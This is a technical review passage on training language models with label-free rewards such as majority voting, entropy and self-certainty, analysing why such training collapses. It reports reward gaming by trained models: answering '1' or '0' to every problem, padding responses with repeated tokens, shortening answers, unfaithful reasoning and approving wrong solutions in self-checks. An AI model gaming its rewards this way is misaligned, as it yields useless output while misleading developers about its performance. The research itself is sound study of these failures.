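| Responses with this answer | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | EMPO reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.500 | +0.77 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.375 | −0.26 |
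| 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.125 | −2.32 |

The close runner-up loses much less under EMPO than under majority voting, which matters if it is the right answer. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the majority vote a "hard sharpener" that discards all information about such runners-up, and warns that in small groups the winning answer may change abruptly.

In EMPO, Zhang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a filter that allows training on a prompt only when its answer-level entropy lies between two thresholds. Above the upper threshold, the answers are too scattered for the most common one to be trustworthy. Below the lower one, the model is already nearly certain, and more training risks overconfidence. For example, if seven of eight responses agree, the entropy is 0.38 nats, and a lower threshold of 0.4 would exclude the prompt. The filter stops training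 on a prompt before the model becomes certain of its answer, but updates from other prompts can still make the model certain. The filter also cannot reverse the collapse once the model gives the same answer to every question.

Training with EMPO on 20,000 unlabelled problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics tests from 30.7 to 48.1, compared with 46.8 for GRPO trained with correct answers. EMPO also works on free-form questions, where a small language model groups answers that mean the same thing. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 32.1 to 50.1. The untrained model scored 46.8 when its prompt included five worked examples, so most of the gain was available without training.

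### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat and colleagues used the majority-vote reward on ordinary training sets and trained for longer, calling the method Self-Rewarded Training. Each update of Qwen2.5-Math-7B used 16 problems with 32 rollouts each, and they computed advantages with RLOO. They trained separately on 12,000 MATH problems, 919 old AIME problems, and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems. They tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

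On MATH and the old AIME problems, accuracy rose about as much as it did in training with correct answers. On DAPO, it rose at a similar rate at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 updates at roughly 75% of the accuracy that training with correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. One pass through DAPO takes 1,087 updates, so the decline began before the model had seen every problem once, and overtraining on repeated problems cannot explain it. The model also collapsed on MATH, but only after more than two passes, or over 1,500 updates. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

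As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model suddenly jumped. By update 1,200, the model was responding to every problem with a few incoherent tokens and a boxed "1". One response consisted of the word "espionage", a dash and the answer.

This kind of collapse need not lower token-level entropy. By the chain rule, the entropy of a whole response splits into two parts:

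H(response) = H(answer) + H(text | answer)

A majority vote acts directly only on the first part, the entropy of the final answer. If a model writes 20 tokens, each drawn evenly from 1,000 possibilities, and then always answers "1", the entropy of the answer is zero, but the second part, the entropy of the text given the answer, is 138 nats. The text probably became garbled because the reward no longer depended on it. While a model still works out its answers, garbled reasoning scatters them and lowers its reward. Once the answer is always "1", garbled text gets the same reward as a careful derivation, and the KL penalty was too weak to keep the text coherent.

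Average token-level entropy can also stay almost constant while the answers become less varied. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), it fell by only 0.015 nats per token as majority-vote training locked in wrong answers, because routine tokens outnumber the few that decide an answer. A better warning sign is how often the same final answer appears across unrelated problems, which also needs no labels to measure.

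Shafayat and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, as TTRL does. The model soon gave almost the same answer each time it saw a given problem, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. They suggest that a large dataset is more dangerous because the model's answers to each new problem still disagree, and training can remove all this disagreement by making the model give one answer to every problem. This may be why TTRL's runs on small test sets did not end with the same answer to every question.

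### Correct reasoning, then "0"

Collapse can leave the reasoning intact. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. Its accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 updates. At update 846, on a problem about preparing a sugar solution of a given concentration, the model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but boxed "0" as its final answer. On a problem about a wheel slowed by friction, it derived the right formula for the top speed and also boxed "0". Both responses received the full reward of 1 because all the other rollouts had boxed "0" too.

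This model could still solve the problems, but its final answers no longer followed from its reasoning. A reader who checked only the reasoning would not have noticed anything wrong.

Of the models Rahman and colleagues trained with majority voting, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text, improved and kept its gains. To find out what distinguishes such models, they trained several models on eight problems with correct answers. They then measured diversity, which is how many different lines of reasoning a model used, and faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning supports the final answer, as judged by another language model. On mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had more diverse reasoning than the Qwen models but generalised worse, and many of its correct answers did not follow from what it had written. Faithfulness was therefore a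 better predictor of generalisation than diversity, although the measurements covered only eight prompts at a time.

In a second experiment, Rahman and colleagues tested whether extra training beforehand would help models learn from a majority-vote reward. They trained some copies of the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned copies with and without this training on 43,500 solved problems. Half of these were fine-tuned on full reasoning traces and the other half only on final solutions. Under the majority-vote reward, only the models fine-tuned on reasoning traces improved substantially, and those also trained on the mathematical text improved most.

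Faithful reasoning may protect against a constant answer, because a model whose answers follow from its reasoning would have to change the reasoning before it could answer "0" to everything. But the standard run in this study lasted 496 updates, and Qwen2.5-3B collapsed only after 500, so good preparation may have only delayed collapse. Mathematical pretraining alone doesn't guarantee protection, since Shafayat and colleagues' model had it too. Their training set also included problems the model could never solve, whereas Rahman and colleagues had used correct answers to remove every problem that a model solved either never or always in 16 attempts.

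### Remedies

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways of avoiding collapse on DAPO. Of these, only fixing the labels in advance removes the incentive to give a constant answer.

For early stopping, they set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with correct answers, and chose the checkpoint that did best on them. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at almost the same update, so a small labelled sample was enough to find a nearly optimal stopping point. Early stopping doesn't change the reward, and the model would still collapse if training continued. It also requires labels, which the original method did not.

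The fixed-label experiment took a majority vote on each problem once, before training, and stored the winning answers as pseudo-labels. A model that learns to answer "1" to everything is then rewarded only on problems whose stored answer is 1. If that is 3% of problems, its average reward is 0.03, whereas a live vote would give it 1. Training was stable and reached an accuracy comparable to the peak under live voting. A model can exploit Intuitor's frozen scorer by adding text, but that doesn't work here because the reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the stored one.

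Fixed labels have a different weakness. They give the model full reward for repeating the untrained model's mistakes. *Steepest Paths First* trained a model on labels of this kind and found that after 100 updates, its accuracy on single responses was still 16.9 points above its starting level. But pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 responses is correct, had fallen 4.9 points below its starting level. The model had stopped producing some correct answers that it used to produce occasionally. Later methods compromise by taking labels from a slowly updated copy of the model.

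For the third remedy, Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO. They ranked problems by how often the untrained model solved them or, without using correct answers, by the share of its responses that agreed with the majority. Neither version collapsed during three passes, and accuracy became comparable to that from training on all of DAPO with correct answers. Three passes through a third of the data take as many updates as one pass through all of it, so training continued well beyond the point where majority voting on all of DAPO began to fail. The average reward quickly rose to about 0.9, which left little to learn from and little to gain from a constant answer. But a constant answer would still earn a reward of 1, and Shafayat and colleagues note that longer training could end in collapse.

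Another way to remove the incentive is to bring back the class-balance term. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers and learning on one problem affects the others. Majority voting then amplifies any shared drift towards one answer. To counter this, the paper adds a bonus proportional to the marginal entropy of the answers in each batch. The bonus has no effect when the two answers are equally common overall, so the model can still become certain about each problem. In the simplified model, any bonus weight above ½ suppresses the shared drift at every level of confidence. In a neural network, however, suppressing that drift did not protect accuracy, because the network could drift in other ways that affected many problems at once.

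### When wrong votes still help

In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that the effect of a wrong majority should be judged over the whole batch, because each update adds up the gradients from many prompts and applies the sum to shared parameters. They found that in batches of 64 or more, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. If each problem affected only its own answers, a wrong majority could only do harm. With shared updates, the effect depends on whether the errors from different prompts add up or cancel.

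They compare the update from majority votes with the one correct answers would have produced from the same responses:

G_vote = (1 − s) G_correct + E

Here s is the part of the correct update missing from the majority-vote update, and E is an error at right angles to the correct update. A positive s acts like a lower learning rate, while E moves the model in a different direction.

The size of E depends on how strongly the errors resemble each other. If B gradients have the same length and an average pairwise cosine of ρ, the length of their sum is proportional to

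√(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ))

For Qwen3-4B-Base, the gradients from correct rewards had a ρ of about 0.022 on problems with a correct majority. The errors' ρ was below 0.001, no higher than random rewards would give. Suppose 30% of votes are wrong and, for simplicity, that each error is as long as a correct gradient. The combined error is then about 48% as long as the combined correct gradient with 16 prompts, and 21% as long with 256. The percentage falls because the combined length of unrelated errors grows with the square root of the batch size, while the combined correct gradient grows faster. If the errors resembled each other as much as the correct gradients do, the percentage would not fall below 30% at any batch size.

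Wilson and colleagues tested this by flipping some correct rewards at random and others by a shared rule that favoured short wrong responses over long correct ones. The last column below is the estimated cosine between the expected update and the update from correct rewards, where 1 means the same direction.

| Reward for Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Wrong rewards | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
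| Flips by a shared rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by a shared rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Answer of a randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.96 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | – | 0.90 |

The value above 1 is due to sampling error. Random flips left the direction intact, while the shared rule nearly destroyed it, even though both produced the same number of wrong rewards. Rewarding the answer of a randomly chosen response gives each answer an average reward equal to its share of the responses, which is the reward EMPO uses. This reward did slightly worse than the majority vote because it favours common answers on every prompt, including those where the majority is already right.

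Training on some problems can correct a wrong majority answer on others, which is the transfer that TTRL's results seemed to require. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority votes, using 256 prompts per step, and tested it on the 134 hardest MATH500 problems, which were not part of its training. The untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%), about three times the rate expected from chance differences between samples. Only three of the other 68 changed from right to wrong.

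The argument fails when wrong answers push the model in the same direction, as they do once "1" starts winning votes on many unrelated problems. A larger batch then strengthens that push along with the signal. Wilson and colleagues expect the same problem when misconceptions are widespread, or when training repeats the same prompts until their errors accumulate. Small batches are also a risk. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared signal outweighs the differences between prompts only in batches of more than roughly 37 to 66 prompts, depending on the model, and Shafayat and colleagues used 16. But consecutive small updates also average out some errors, so batch size alone may not explain the collapse.

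Their training run was also too short to show whether the errors stay unrelated. It lasted 26 steps, or 52 updates, while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after at least 400. Errors from different steps already had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards, so they were accumulating slightly faster than chance. The entropy rose sharply after step 15. By step 20, training with correct answers had raised the accuracy of a 64-response majority on MATH500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority voting had raised it only to 77.2%.

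Fixed labels also weakened the update in the study. At step 20, labels from the untrained model were almost as accurate as current votes (33% correct, against 35%), but they produced only 63% of the correct update, while current votes produced 98%. Their error at right angles to the correct update was also somewhat larger. Shafayat and colleagues reached a similar peak accuracy with either kind of label, so accepting a weaker update seems reasonable in order to remove the reward for a constant answer.

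## Five label-free rewards compared: how and when each collapses

The runs described so far used different models, datasets and training software, so it is hard to tell whether a collapse came from the reward or from something else. He et al. (ICLR 2026) trained one small model with five label-free rewards under the same conditions. They also proved a theorem about majority voting, and they call eventual collapse "inevitable". Their experiments cover more rewards and settings than any of the earlier studies, but don't establish that collapse is inevitable.

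### How repeated votes concentrate the answers

For a fixed reward, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so every response with the majority answer gets the same factor, e^(1/β), and every other response gets 1. If the majority answer starts with a share p, its share under the best policy is

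p* = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

One gradient step does not reach p*, so the proof by He and colleagues treats each step as covering some fraction f of the distance from p to p*. The share of the majority answer then converges to 1 if the same answer wins the vote at every step and f never falls below some positive minimum. The relative probabilities of the responses that end in the winning answer do not change, so the derivations can remain varied.

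The theorem as stated assumes only that the share rises at every step, which is too weak. A share that goes from 0.4 to 0.45, 0.475 and so on, with the increase halving each time, rises forever without passing 0.5. The minimum on f in the proof rules this out.

The proof also assumes that each round uses the latest model as its reference, which matters a great deal. Suppose β = 1, the majority answer starts with a share of 0.4, and each round fully reaches the best policy.

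| Round | Reference moves each round | Reference stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The factor e applies again in every round if the reference moves. If the reference is fixed, neither it nor the reward changes after round 1, so the best policy stays the same and the share remains at 0.644. The corresponding theorem in *PowerFlow* includes the moving reference in the objective and uses expected rewards, so it does not have to assume that the same answer keeps winning.

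Training without a KL penalty resembles the case where the reference moves. An idealised natural policy gradient step with learning rate η solves exactly this problem, with the current model as the reference and β = 1/η. So β in the theorem describes how small each step is, whereas the KL penalty in a training program usually has a fixed reference.

### Why a coefficient of 0.005 hardly matters

A fixed reference limits the majority share, but the limit depends strongly on β. The table shows the share an answer would reach if it won every vote, for three values of its share under the reference model.

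| β | e^(1/β) | Starts at 40% | Starts at 1% | Starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 64% | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 99% | 60% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.99% | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 100% | 100% | 99.999% |
| 0.005 | 7 × 10⁸⁶ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

He et al. tested a coefficient of 0.005. At that value, an answer the reference model would almost never give can still become the only answer the trained model gives, as long as it keeps winning the vote.

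In the row for β = 0.1, an answer that starts at 40% can still become almost certain, so the model keeps the benefit of sharpening. But a constant answer that the reference gives once in a million samples reaches only 2.2% even when every vote rewards it, and it would then probably lose the next vote. A stock answer such as "1", which the reference might give 1% of the time on many problems, could still sustain itself. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact figures, but not enough for a coefficient of 0.005 to prevent collapse.

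### Certainty is not the same as collapse

A model that satisfied the theorem could still be useful. Suppose the starting model gives the right answer to one problem in 40% of its responses, more often than any other answer. On a second problem, 30% of its responses are right and 50% give the same wrong answer. Training with the majority-voting reward raises accuracy to 100% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, so average accuracy rises from 35% to 50% and stays there. In general, the final accuracy equals the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote, which is often higher than that of its single responses.

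Real training can do better or worse than this prediction. TTRL beats the starting model's majority vote even when that vote uses 1,024 responses. On AIME 2024, He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% with such a vote before training and 68.1% with single responses after it. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. A model that answers "1" to everything does far worse than its starting majority vote. In both cases, some majority answers must change during training, but the theorem assumes that none do.

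He and colleagues checked this assumption by training on four MATH500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer never changed in 50 steps, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% on every problem. With that many rollouts, sampling error hardly mattered, and training on one problem at a time ruled out influence from other problems. Their main experiments, however, used eight rollouts and 64 problems per step. An answer with a share of 12.7%, the starting figure for one of the four problems, appears at most once in eight rollouts 73% of the time, so it will often lose the vote.

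A second check is harder to reconcile with the theorem. The researchers sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts, fixed the rewards by majority vote, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, which they take to confirm that training can reach the predicted limit. But accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 fell to zero. A model that had settled on its original majority answers should still have solved some of those problems, so training had probably damaged this model in a way the theorem does not describe.

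The theorem also covers only majority voting. For other rewards, He and colleagues sketch an argument that assumes a more probable response always gets a higher reward. This holds for a reward equal to the response's probability, but not for log-probability divided by length, as the earlier comparison of a 10-token and a 100-token response showed. The paper also excludes self-certainty from the argument. So for most of the five rewards, the evidence that they sharpen the starting distribution is experimental.

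### Slow decline, short answers and repetition

The main comparison used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and one pass through DAPO's roughly 17,000 problems, which took about 270 steps. It used no KL penalty and limited responses to 7,168 tokens. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each reward.

| Reward | What it measures | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Whether the final answer is the most common one | Slow decline |
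| Self-certainty | Average distance of the next-token distributions from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | Product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Negative entropy per token, averaged | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Log-probability per token, averaged | Repetition |

Majority voting and self-certainty were the most stable, and neither collapsed within the single pass. He et al. suggest that majority voting avoids the other failures because it doesn't score individual tokens, and that self-certainty pushes less strongly than a direct reward for probability.

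The probability reward favours short responses because every additional token multiplies the score by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003. A model can therefore raise its score far more by leaving out its reasoning than by improving it.

Dividing by length removes this advantage but lets the model improve its score by adding low-entropy tokens. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats, or 50 nats in total. If the model adds 900 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats each, the total rises to 59 nats, but the average falls from 0.5 to 0.059, so the response gets a much better score. The model can easily produce such tokens by repeating itself, because a phrase that has already occurred several times is very likely to occur again.

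This result applies to averaged rewards. Agarwal and colleagues used sums in their reinforcement learning, and under a sum the 900 extra tokens would have lowered the reward by 9 nats. Averaging can also lead to shorter text. In Zhang and colleagues' runs that collapsed under averaged entropy rewards, responses suddenly became much shorter. A response of only a few highly predictable tokens also has a low average entropy. Whether responses grow or shrink presumably depends on the model and the settings. A developer can watch for both by tracking response length, which requires no labels.

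### Temperature, batches, rollouts and the KL penalty

He and colleagues then varied four settings one at a time, again on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

With majority voting, sampling temperatures of 0.6 and 0.8 made the model settle too early on answers that were often wrong. At 1.2 the model stayed stable for longer but reached a lower peak, so 1.0 was the best compromise. The probability reward and both entropy rewards did better at 1.2, which delayed their collapse considerably. Self-certainty did worse at 1.2, where the model's entropy stayed high and its accuracy suffered.

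Mini-batch size had the largest effect. In each step, the program samples responses to 64 problems and either uses them all for one update or splits them into mini-batches for several updates. Majority voting was most stable with one update per step. With mini-batches of one problem, the model collapsed within 20 steps. He et al. attribute this to stale rewards, because after the first few updates the model differs from the one that produced the responses and the votes. Stale rewards may be part of the cause, but 20 steps of 64 updates make 1,280 updates, and the longest-lasting run collapsed after about 1,000. With Adam, the usual optimiser, an update from one problem can move the parameters about as far as an update from 64. Small mini-batches may therefore have sped up collapse mainly by fitting more training into each step. The experiment did not compare runs with equal numbers of updates.

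Training collapsed sooner with more rollouts per problem. Majority voting collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, while runs with four or eight lasted the whole pass. The two entropy rewards and the probability reward also failed faster with 16 or more. This is a problem for majority voting, because extra rollouts are also the obvious way to make the vote more reliable. He et al. settled on eight.

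Self-certainty was again the exception, staying stable at every mini-batch size and every number of rollouts, but it improved the model very little.

Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed collapse under the majority-voting reward by about 40 steps and made training more erratic. Its effect on the other rewards was just as limited. The researchers conclude that a penalty designed for fixed rewards cannot stabilise training when the reward changes with the model, but a simpler explanation is that the coefficient was far too low.

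A final, longer run combined the most stable settings, but the model still collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

To test whether training corrects mistakes or only reinforces existing preferences, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH500 problems for 100 updates, using the trajectory-level reward. They tracked whether each copy's greedy answer was right.

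In 22 of the 25 runs, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model became more certain. It went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The outcome seemed to depend on the response with the highest reward in each group. On the two problems that improved, that response was usually correct even while the greedy answer was still wrong, so the reward favoured the correct answer. On the problem that got worse, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong.

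These runs fit the idea that training on one problem mostly amplifies what the model already prefers. They also cast doubt on the paper's transfer experiment, in which two held-out problems went from wrong to right. Both problems had also improved when the model was trained on them directly, so the experiment tested transfer only on problems where sharpening helps. It shows that transfer can happen, but not how often training on one problem spoils the answer to another.

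### Stable with 128 problems, collapsed with 512

Training on more problems can cause majority voting to collapse. He et al. drew subsets of DAPO containing between 32 and 16,384 problems and trained on each with majority voting for 600 steps, using 32 problems per step. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the 32-, 128- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

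This test fixes the number of steps, which makes it much better than the comparison of whole datasets, where the model trained for one pass over 8,000 to 56,000 problems. Training on the larger datasets gave worse results, but it also took up to seven times as many steps.

The model can even train on wrong answers without breaking down, if there are few enough of them. In another run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32 and agreement was still rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved by a few points. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 itself also stayed stable for 600 steps, and the researchers recommend such training on a small test set as a safe use of these rewards. It is safe in that the model keeps its general abilities,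 though it can still become certain of wrong answers to the problems it trains on.

He and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a model can memorise 32 answers through small, local adjustments, whereas hundreds of problems force broader changes. In support, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems and about twice that on 512. But the small runs may also have drifted less because they had largely stopped learning, as in Shafayat and colleagues' run on 30 AIME problems. Over 600 steps, the model sees each problem 600 times in the set of 32 and about 38 times in the set of 512.

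*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* explains this more exactly with a simplified two-answer model. Each of N problems has its own parameter, and one shared parameter shifts the answers to all the problems in the same direction. Each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives the signal from every problem. While the model is undecided, a small shared shift changes some votes, and the changed votes enlarge the shift. Once a problem's answer is nearly certain, it resists the shift. When N is larger, each problem takes longer to reach that point, so the shared shift has more time to grow.

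The outcome depends on how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, λ, and on the share p that each problem's majority answer has at the start. With three rollouts per problem, the simulations collapsed when

λ² N ln(0.0962/F) > 2.6, where F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

If λ is 0.1 and the majority answers start at 60%, F is 0.048 and the critical number of problems is about 370. If they start at 70%, the critical number rises to about 1,900. Above 79%, the shared shift shrinks from the beginning, and the simulated model never collapses, no matter how many problems there are or how long training lasts. Nobody knows λ for a language model, so the formula can't predict the threshold that He and colleagues found. It does explain why a threshold should exist, and why models that start less certain would collapse with fewer problems.

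The paper also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction from this network prevented collapse, and restoring the direction made it collapse again. The paper's numerical predictions ranked the runs by risk, but they were no more accurate about whether a run would collapse than always predicting collapse.

### Time to collapse as a measure of the starting model

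How long a model trains under a given reward before collapsing may reveal something about the model. He et al. define the Model Collapse Step as the step at which the accuracy of the majority-vote rewards drops below 1%. They compared it with each model's gain on AIME 2024 from one pass of ordinary training with correct answers.

| Starting model | Model Collapse Step | Gain from correct answers (points) | Pass@256 minus pass@1 (points) |
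|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

The collapse step has a rank correlation of 0.99 with the gain, compared with 0.85 for the last column, a common measure of how much room a model has to improve. When majority voting works for longer on a model, more of its most frequent answers are presumably correct, and training with correct answers can build on those too. Seven models are a small sample, though, and five of them are from the Qwen family.

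Reward accuracy also falls to 1% only very late in a collapse. While a model's answers still vary, the "lucky hits" that Zuo and colleagues described keep reward accuracy high even if the majority answer is wrong. It drops below 1% only when nearly all the rollouts agree and nearly all are wrong. By then the model has long passed its best checkpoint, so a developer cannot use the collapse step to decide when to stop training.

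He and colleagues describe the measure as needing no correct answers, but they compute reward accuracy by comparing the rewards with them. A developer without correct answers could look for the step at which all the rollouts agree, or at which the same answer appears across unrelated problems. They do not test whether those steps predict gains equally well.

They also propose a version that uses fewer tokens, with mini-batches of one problem, which makes every model collapse sooner. By their estimate, it uses 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, against 6.66 billion for training them with correct answers. That estimate counts 32 problems per step. With their default of 64, the reduction would be 2.8-fold instead of 5.6-fold. This version also ranks the models less accurately. In the order of the table, the collapse steps become 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195, which lowers the rank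 correlation to 0.86, about the same as for pass@256. Measuring pass@256 on the 30 AIME problems takes roughly a third as many tokens, but it requires the correct answers.

Both the starting model and the settings affect when collapse happens. The seven models lasted between 34 and 383 steps under the same settings, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base alone lasted anywhere from fewer than 20 steps to about 1,000 when the settings varied. According to the paper's abstract, the starting model determines when collapse happens "rather than engineering choices", which is a sharper contrast than these results support.

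### A model that checks its own solutions

On some tasks, a model can reward itself without relying on agreement or confidence. In the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example making 46 from 3, 7 and 25. Finding 25 + 3 × 7 takes some searching, but checking it takes two operations. He et al. had a model write a solution and then judge it in response to a separate prompt, and they used its verdict as the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles with this method, which they call self-verification.

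Both models kept improving throughout the 500 to 600 steps of training and ended well above the same models trained with the trajectory-level entropy reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the models began to produce wrong solutions that passed the check. Verdict accuracy then recovered to above 50%, while the share of correct solutions continued to rise.

We can learn little from an accuracy of just over 50% alone, because a judge that approved every solution would be right whenever the solution was right. But that judge would give every rollout the same reward, and the model would stop learning. The models kept learning, so the verdicts must still have distinguished good solutions from bad ones to some extent.

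The method depends on how well the model follows the checking instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two prompts. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward because the rules of arithmetic determine whether a solution is right. One expression can't solve puzzles with different numbers, so a correct check removes the incentive to give the same answer every time. But the model being trained does the checking, and it could in principle drift towards approving everything. A short program could check Countdown perfectly with little compute, so the result matters mainly for tasks where no such program exists, and the paper tests none of those. The paper also leaves out majority voting, which lasted about 1,000 steps on DAPO at its most stable, so self-verification's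 600 steps without a collapse are encouraging but not conclusive.

### Is collapse inevitable?

He et al. summarise their main experiments as showing that "eventual collapse is inevitable" once confidence no longer matches correctness. The longer version of the paper concludes that collapse is "not an engineering problem but a fundamental limitation". The conference version concludes more cautiously, noting that small, specialised datasets can avoid collapse.

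The evidence for the strong claim is that collapse occurred under several rewards and in most of the model families tested, and that tuning only postponed it. There is also a reason to expect it, since a constant answer earns full reward from a live majority vote and the theorem shows how an answer that keeps winning the vote takes over. But the theorem does not explain how one answer comes to win on every problem, and several runs had not collapsed when they ended. Self-certainty was still stable with every number of rollouts tested. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had learned from a stronger reasoning model's solutions, kept its reward accuracy above 80% for the whole pass through DAPO. These models might have collapsed later, since most runs lasted only that one pass and the paper describes just one set-up that continued to 1,000 steps.

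The evidence on model size is thin and inconsistent. The main experiments used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the largest model in any experiment had 8 billion. According to He and colleagues, smaller models last longer before collapsing: Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted Qwen3-4B-Base, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics outlasted its 8-billion-parameter counterpart by about 40 steps. But in their table of collapse steps, Qwen3-8B-Base outlasted Qwen3-1.7B-Base by 103 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B outlasted Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed at step 160 in that table but remained stable for a full pass through the training data in another experiment with what appear to be the same settings. Results vary so much between runs that neither trend is strong evidence about models a hundred times larger.

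The tuning also left out some of the most promising settings. The learning rate stayed at one millionth throughout, although Zhao and colleagues had stabilised a collapsing 7-billion-parameter model partly by lowering theirs 30-fold. The only KL coefficient tried was 0.005. By the calculation above, a coefficient about 20 times larger would still let a common answer become nearly certain, but an answer the starting model almost never gives could no longer remain the majority answer. Confident models never collapsed in the simulations in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, which also suggests that collapse depends on conditions a developer could change.

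The experiments establish only that small models trained on 512 or more problems with a live vote and little or no KL penalty usually collapse, often within a few hundred steps. Testing the stronger claim would require runs of several thousand steps with a KL coefficient near 0.1, on models larger than 8 billion parameters.

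## Code generation: confidence rewards without a final answer to vote on

Correct programs for the same task can look very different. To add up the numbers from 1 to n, one program loops over them and another returns n(n + 1)/2. A majority vote on the text would count these as two answers, and 16 correct programs might get one vote each. He and colleagues point out that voting needs a way to extract answers and a rule for comparing them. Confidence rewards need neither, because token-level and trajectory-level entropy apply to a program as they do to any other sequence of tokens. EM-RL had already produced gains of four to five points in programming.

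### Voting on what programs do

In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) compare sampled programs by running them all on the same inputs and checking how far their outputs agree. This requires test inputs but not the correct outputs. They sampled 64 programs per problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and chose the one whose outputs agreed most with the others. This solved 41.2% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 30.8% for a single program.

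When they used the vote as a training reward, the accuracy of single programs rose to 36.9%, which was below the vote's accuracy before training. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to 45.0%. That drop is within the margin of error, but the share fell in all four versions of the training. In mathematics, TTRL had surpassed the accuracy of its starting vote. Launer and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortage of "lucky hits". Their model's wrong programs often agreed with each other, so the vote rewarded them.

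Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, measured how often programs are wrong even though their outputs match the majority's. The model wrote ten inputs for each problem, and each program's score was the share of inputs on which it gave the most common output. Among programs with a perfect score, 44% of Qwen3-4B's and 52% of Qwen3-8B's were wrong. In one problem, the program must print 1 + N + N² + … + Nᴹ, or "inf" if the sum exceeds a billion. All 16 programs gave the same outputs on all ten inputs, but for N = 2 and M = 29, two of them printed 1,073,741,823 instead of "inf".

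Low agreement is a better guide, since Qwen3-4B's programs with an agreement score of 0.5 or less failed 92% of the time, compared with about 74% overall. Xu and colleagues' method, ERPO, therefore ignores the half of each group with the highest agreement and lowers the probability of the rest. It also penalises token-level entropy above 0.5.

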